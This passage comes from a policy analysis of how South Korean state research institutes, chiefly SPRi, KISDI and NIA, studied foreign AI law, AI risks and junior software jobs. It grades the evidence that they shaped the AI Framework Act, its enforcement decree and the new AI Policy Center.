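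That conclusion is sound for the period since 2018, but it is limited reassurance for someone graduating now, because entry-level jobs can be more numerous than in 2018 and still have fallen sharply since their peak. The forecasts cover software workers of all ages, so they could prove correct even if beginners struggle. SPRi also reports that the profitability of listed software companies worldwide improved up to mid-2026, but companies can become more profitable while employing fewer juniors.

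The software industry survey suggests another way AI could hurt beginners. Companies that retrain their current staff for AI work have fewer openings for newcomers, even if AI can't yet do a newcomer's job. The drop in new hiring for these roles is consistent with this explanation, but it came after the fall in graduate employment, so it can't explain the 2022–2024 figures.

SPRi recommends training beginners to direct and check AI systems as well as write code, with companies leading the training through real projects and apprenticeships. The emphasis on experience makes sense if employers are asking newcomers for skills that people used to learn on the job. But a company may pay to train someone who then leaves for a competitor, so SPRi wants the government to give companies incentives to train people. If AI is permanently replacing junior work, however, better training will mostly change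 who gets the remaining jobs.

A related SPRi report in August 2026 compared AI education at eight foreign universities and recommended building AI skills into every major, according to 김 (2026), *AI 학과 늘리기만으론 부족…"모든 전공에 AI 역량 심어야"*. At the University of Surrey, for example, civil engineering students check AI-generated designs with hand calculations and computer models, and teachers assess how they found and corrected the errors. Toronto combines eight months of courses with an eight-month research internship. These examples illustrate what a university could do, but they aren't evidence that graduates find better jobs. SPRi warned against copying these programmes directly and suggested judging programmes by curriculum changes and practical experience instead of enrolment. Adding graduates' employment to those measures would connect the advice to the problem in the jobs study.

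### Use in plans and budgets

SPRi intends the AI industry survey to help with policy-making and the design of support programmes. 장 and colleagues say the current survey is of limited use for policy because it misses so many of the newer products and services. They expect the new categories to be useful for the national AI strategy, policy on digital transformation in industry and the government's plan for training AI workers. These aims and expectations don't show that an official has used the survey's figures to set a target or a budget.

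## How did the institutes read foreign AI law, and did they shape the AI Framework Act?

SPRi studied the main foreign AI laws before South Korea passed its own, but wrote most of its advice for companies, not legislators. KISDI drew on foreign principles for the national ethics documents, but those documents are voluntary, so they are weak evidence of what it thought about binding laws such as the EU's. The main evidence that either institute shaped the text of the AI Framework Act is timing.

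### SPRi on the EU AI Act

The European Union gave final approval to its AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, in May 2024. SPRi published a study of it on 6 August, less than five months before the National Assembly passed the Korean Act. In *유럽연합 인공지능법(EU AI Act)의 주요내용 및 시사점*, 안, 박 and 장 (2024) explain how the EU sorts AI systems by risk and sets stricter duties for the riskier ones.

| Risk level | Examples | Main rule |
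|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; collecting faces from the internet to build a recognition database | Ban, with some exceptions |
| High | Credit scoring, marking exams, screening job applicants | Risk management, data checks, logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or synthetic content |
| Low | Everyday commercial and personal uses | Voluntary codes of conduct |

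The fine for supplying a banned system can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach 15 million euros or 3%, again whichever is higher. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate duties.

A Korean company that sells a credit-scoring system to a German bank must comply with the EU AI Act even if it has no office in the EU. Before the sale, it must put the system through a conformity assessment and register it in an EU database. Because the bank uses the system on people, it must appoint someone to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and assess the effects on fundamental rights.

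안 and colleagues expected the law to become a global standard and other countries to consult it when writing their own. Their annex covers five alternatives. The United States relied on executive orders and companies' voluntary commitments, and China wrote separate rules for particular technologies. Britain left existing regulators to apply five common principles. Japan had guidelines but had begun to consider a law, and Canada had a bill on "high-impact" systems.

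The study says little about which of these approaches South Korea should follow. It mainly advises companies to check whether their products fall under the banned or high-risk categories and to watch how the EU enforces the rules. It includes a checklist adapted from Gartner, a consultancy. One question is whether a product recognises users' emotions, for example by judging from CCTV whether students are paying attention. If the answer is "yes", the company should consider whether the use is banned. The question is broader than the law, which bans inferring emotions only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. That is sensible for a first check, but a company that relied on the question alone could drop a legal product.

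### The AI safety report

SPRi published *AI 위험유형 및 사례분석* (노, 유, 장 and colleagues, 2024), an AI safety report funded by MSIT, on 1 November 2024. It deals with disagreement among researchers and governments about what the risks of AI are, a problem that comes before regulation. The report compares four lists of these risks.

An international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions, effects on society, and "cross-cutting" factors that make other risks worse. The US standards institute NIST lists 12 risks of generative AI. Researchers at MIT extracted more than 700 risks from 43 earlier documents and sorted them into seven domains. A team led by Yi Zeng, which SPRi describes as Chinese, found 314 risks in government rules and company policies.

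SPRi combined these into 30 categories and marked whether each list covered them mostly, partly or not at all.

| List | Categories out of 30 that it leaves out, by SPRi's marking |
|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | 3 |
| MIT | 8 |
| NIST | 12 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 15 |

노 and colleagues concluded that Bengio's classification was the broadest, especially on social risks. But their method favoured this result, because they started from Bengio's categories and added risks they found elsewhere, so Bengio's list was bound to have few gaps. Five of the 30 categories, including unclear liability and the difficulty of tracing where a model has been deployed, appear only in Bengio's list. Starting from Zeng's 314 risks could have produced a different result.

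The conclusion is still useful for lawmakers, because a law can address liability and slow regulation. 노 and colleagues wanted any discussion of AI risk to include these cross-cutting factors, but they considered NIST's narrower list more practical for companies managing their own systems.

The United States, Britain and Japan had each assigned work on advanced AI to a dedicated safety institute. In the United States, NIST offered companies a voluntary framework for managing risk. Britain's institute published Bengio's report, and Japan put its institute inside an agency of the economy ministry. South Korea was planning a safety institute too. 노 and colleagues noted that the Assembly was considering some bills centred on safety rules and others on promoting industry.

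They advised the government to balance the two aims and to make the public more aware of the risks. In an MSIT survey, 57% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its potential risks, and 19.1% thought the opposite. These figures are poor evidence of low awareness, since people can know about a risk and still think the benefits are larger. In the same survey, 34.6% chose an AI law and ethics standards as the government's top priority, more than chose any other option.

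### Advice for exporters

SPRi published further work on foreign law on 10 December 2025, after the Korean Act had passed but before it took effect. *국내 SW기업 해외진출 관련 정책·규제 동향 및 대응방향* (류 and 유, 2025) compared AI and cybersecurity rules in the US, the EU, China, Japan, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. It rated each market's strictness on a four-level scale, from binding legal duties to laws still under discussion.

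They found the EU and China strict and the other markets fairly open. They advised companies entering the EU to build compliance into a product from the start. Translation and analysis tools face much lighter duties there than medical imaging or credit scoring. A Korean company might reduce its burden by supplying only the model while a European partner sells the finished system. But 류 and 유 warn that regulators could still treat the Korean company as the provider, depending on the contract and on who really controls the system. In Thailand, which was drafting a law, they suggested starting with low-risk services.

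Parts of the report need checking before a company relies on them. 류 and 유 describe Japan's AI promotion law of May 2025 but later conclude that Japan has only guidelines. They also say the EU's transparency duties for limited-risk systems applied from February 2025, but the law had set August 2026. They put the maximum fixed fine for giving EU authorities misleading information at 750,000 euros, while SPRi's earlier study gives the correct figure of 7.5 million euros.

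류 and 유 saw the EU's plan to delay its high-risk rules as extra time for Korean companies to prepare. The European Commission had proposed starting the rules 6 or 12 months after it judged standards and guidance to be ready, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU has since adopted those two dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

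### From 19 bills to an amended Act

SPRi's three main studies of 2024 on foreign approaches came out while the Assembly was considering the bills that it merged into the Act.

| Date | Step in the law | Related work by an institute |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | A first AI bill reaches the Assembly | KISDI is working on the 2020 Ethics Standards |
| 26 December 2024 | The Assembly passes a text merged from 19 bills | SPRi has published on safety institutes (July), the EU AI Act (August) and AI risks (November) |
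| September 2025 | MSIT releases a draft enforcement decree | |
| 12 November to 22 December 2025 | Formal public comment on the decree | SPRi publishes its report for exporters |
| 22 January 2026 | The Act comes into force | KISDI and MSIT are revising the ethics document |
| 21 July 2026 | The remaining amendments take effect | |

When the AI Framework Act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) described it as combining national policy bodies, support for industry and a basis for trust. None of SPRi's 2024 studies proposed a law that combined all three.

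The institutes' influence on the decree is harder to judge, because officials draft it inside the ministry. Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reports that MSIT said its November draft reflected the views of industry, civic groups, experts and other ministries. The "experts" may have included SPRi or KISDI researchers, but the term is too broad to tell.

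In comments on the September draft, CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, complained that the term "AI business operator" was too broad and applied inconsistently. It wanted separate duties for companies that develop a system and companies that build it into a service. It also objected to the rules on transparency, impact assessments and how the ministry would set the scope of high-impact AI.

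The software industry group BSA (2025) had sent MSIT its concerns in October, and repeated them on the last day of the comment period along with objections to new duties. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2025), a US think tank, praised the Act's support for industry but argued that labelling rules, computing thresholds and the high-impact category would create paperwork without making companies more accountable. These critics mostly represent businesses that would have to comply, or share their concern about costs, so their comments don't help much in judging whether the decree protects the people affected by AI.

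CCIA's complaint about developers and deployers also bears on SPRi's influence. 안 and colleagues had explained in detail how the EU gives separate duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors. If the ministry had used their study as a template for the decree, this separation would have been one of the easiest features to copy, and CCIA would have been less likely to find it missing.

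The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it came into force. Changes to the national AI strategy committee and support for specialists applied from 22 January 2026, and the rest had to wait for a revised decree, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026). The draft decree of May 2026 widened the definition of groups that may have difficulty using AI, adding job seekers, farmers, women returning to work after a career break, and employees of small firms outside the capital region. It also created a way to confirm which AI products public bodies should consider first when buying. MSIT planned to bring the revised decree into force on 21 July, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*.

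The amendments were mainly about promoting AI, based on a comparison of the article headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) with its 2026 version. The new articles cover help with the cost of using AI and the creation of research institutes. The headings for the duties on high-impact AI did not change.

### Where did "high-impact AI" come from?

The high-impact AI category is a good test of influence, because SPRi wrote about similar foreign rules shortly before the Act passed. Articles 33 to 35 cover confirming that a system is high-impact, the responsibilities of the companies involved, and impact assessments. 안 and colleagues described the EU's high-risk category, including its assessment of effects on fundamental rights. In their annex, they noted that Canada's bill used the term "high-impact" and, like the EU's law, concentrated on risky uses.

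Both the idea and the term appeared in an SPRi study 142 days before the vote. But 안 and colleagues were describing foreign law and did not recommend either for South Korea. Anyone drafting a bill could have read the same law directly.

Legislators also had other Korean sources. For their account of the Canadian bill, 안 and colleagues cite a brief that NIA had published in July 2022, two years earlier. They also list a 2024 study of the EU AI Act by the National Assembly Library, which serves the legislators. A Colorado law passed in May 2024 is another possible model for the impact assessments, since it requires them from companies that deploy high-risk AI.

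The Korean Act also differs from the EU's law. Its headings include no article on banned uses, the top level of the EU system. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점*, companies in South Korea can decide for themselves whether a system is high-impact or ask a government body to confirm it. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) describes the Act as a mixture of the European emphasis on rights and the American emphasis on industry, with more weight on industry.

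Showing that SPRi was the source would require a bill that changed after August 2024 to use wording from its study, or a legislator or official who cited it. The shared term "high-impact" is not enough, because Canada had used it since 2022.

### Grading the evidence

Named authorship of a legal text would be the strongest evidence of influence, followed by documented membership of the group that drafted it. Matching text is weaker evidence, because two documents can copy from the same foreign law. Timing is the weakest, because a study can precede a law without affecting it.

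| Part of the law | Best evidence for an institute | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics principles (Article 27) | KISDI ran the expert work and consultation with MSIT | Documented role in the process, but not authorship of particular wording |
| High-impact AI (Articles 33–35) | SPRi had described similar rules in the EU and Canada | Timing and one shared term |
| AI Safety Institute (Article 12) | SPRi had studied the British, US and Japanese institutes | Timing |
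| Enforcement decree | Institute researchers may be among the unnamed experts | Below timing |

Timing is especially weak evidence that SPRi's research led to the AI Safety Institute. SPRi's study of foreign AI safety institutes, *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (2024), appeared on 23 July, but the government had already announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May that it would create its own. The study could have helped officials design the institute, but it can't have given them the idea.

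SPRi may have had more effect on the AI Safety Institute through its staff. 노 and 조, two of the researchers behind SPRi's 2024 safety report, had moved to the institute by the time *AI 안전의 개념과 범위* was published. They wrote this study with SPRi's 유, and it compares definitions of AI safety used by standards bodies, the EU, the OECD, and the US and British institutes. They brought knowledge gained at SPRi to a body named in the Act, but their move isn't evidence that either of them worked on Article 12.

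The low grades reflect only the influence that can be demonstrated. Officials may have read SPRi's studies or phoned its researchers without leaving a public record, and a ministry's institute exists partly to give this kind of help. The same uncertainty applies to KISDI, whose ethics work brought it into regular contact with the ministry while the Act was being developed.

### The ministry chooses NIA

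Article 11 allows MSIT to designate an AI Policy Center to support its policy-making. On 29 April 2026 the ministry designated NIA alone. Kim Hyung-cheol, NIA's president and SPRi's former director, stressed at the centre's opening on 30 June that NIA was the first and only public institution with the designation, as reported by 한 (2026), in *[현장] AI G3 이끌 싱크탱크 첫발…NIA '인공지능정책센터' 출범*. The centre has 59 staff, and its four main tasks all overlap with work that SPRi or KISDI already does.

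| Task of the AI Policy Center | Overlapping work |
|---|---|
| Help prepare the national AI plan and design AI projects for public bodies | SPRi's recommendations on industrial policy |
| Measure AI's effects on the economy, jobs, industry, safety and inclusion | SPRi's surveys and jobs studies; KISDI's research on digital society |
| Report on AI policy and technology in South Korea and abroad | SPRi's trend reports and studies of foreign law |
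| Study AI law and help revise the decree and guidelines | SPRi's legal research; KISDI's work on the ethics principles |

The designation gives NIA a more direct way to influence the law than publishing a study. Its staff will help the ministry revise the decree and guidelines and run the system for confirming high-impact AI, so they will see which cases companies find unclear and can propose changes to the rules. SPRi could study the same problem, but would probably need NIA or the ministry to share the cases.

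NIA's practical duties may help explain the choice. The centre will advise public bodies on budgets and project management as well as write research, which is closer to an agency's work than to that of SPRi or KISDI. The choice therefore does not prove that the ministry considered NIA's research better.

The overlap could be useful if the three bodies check each other's findings. The centre plans to collect data on AI's effects over several years, which could fill a gap left by SPRi's surveys of suppliers. For that to work, NIA and SPRi would first have to reconcile their survey definitions.
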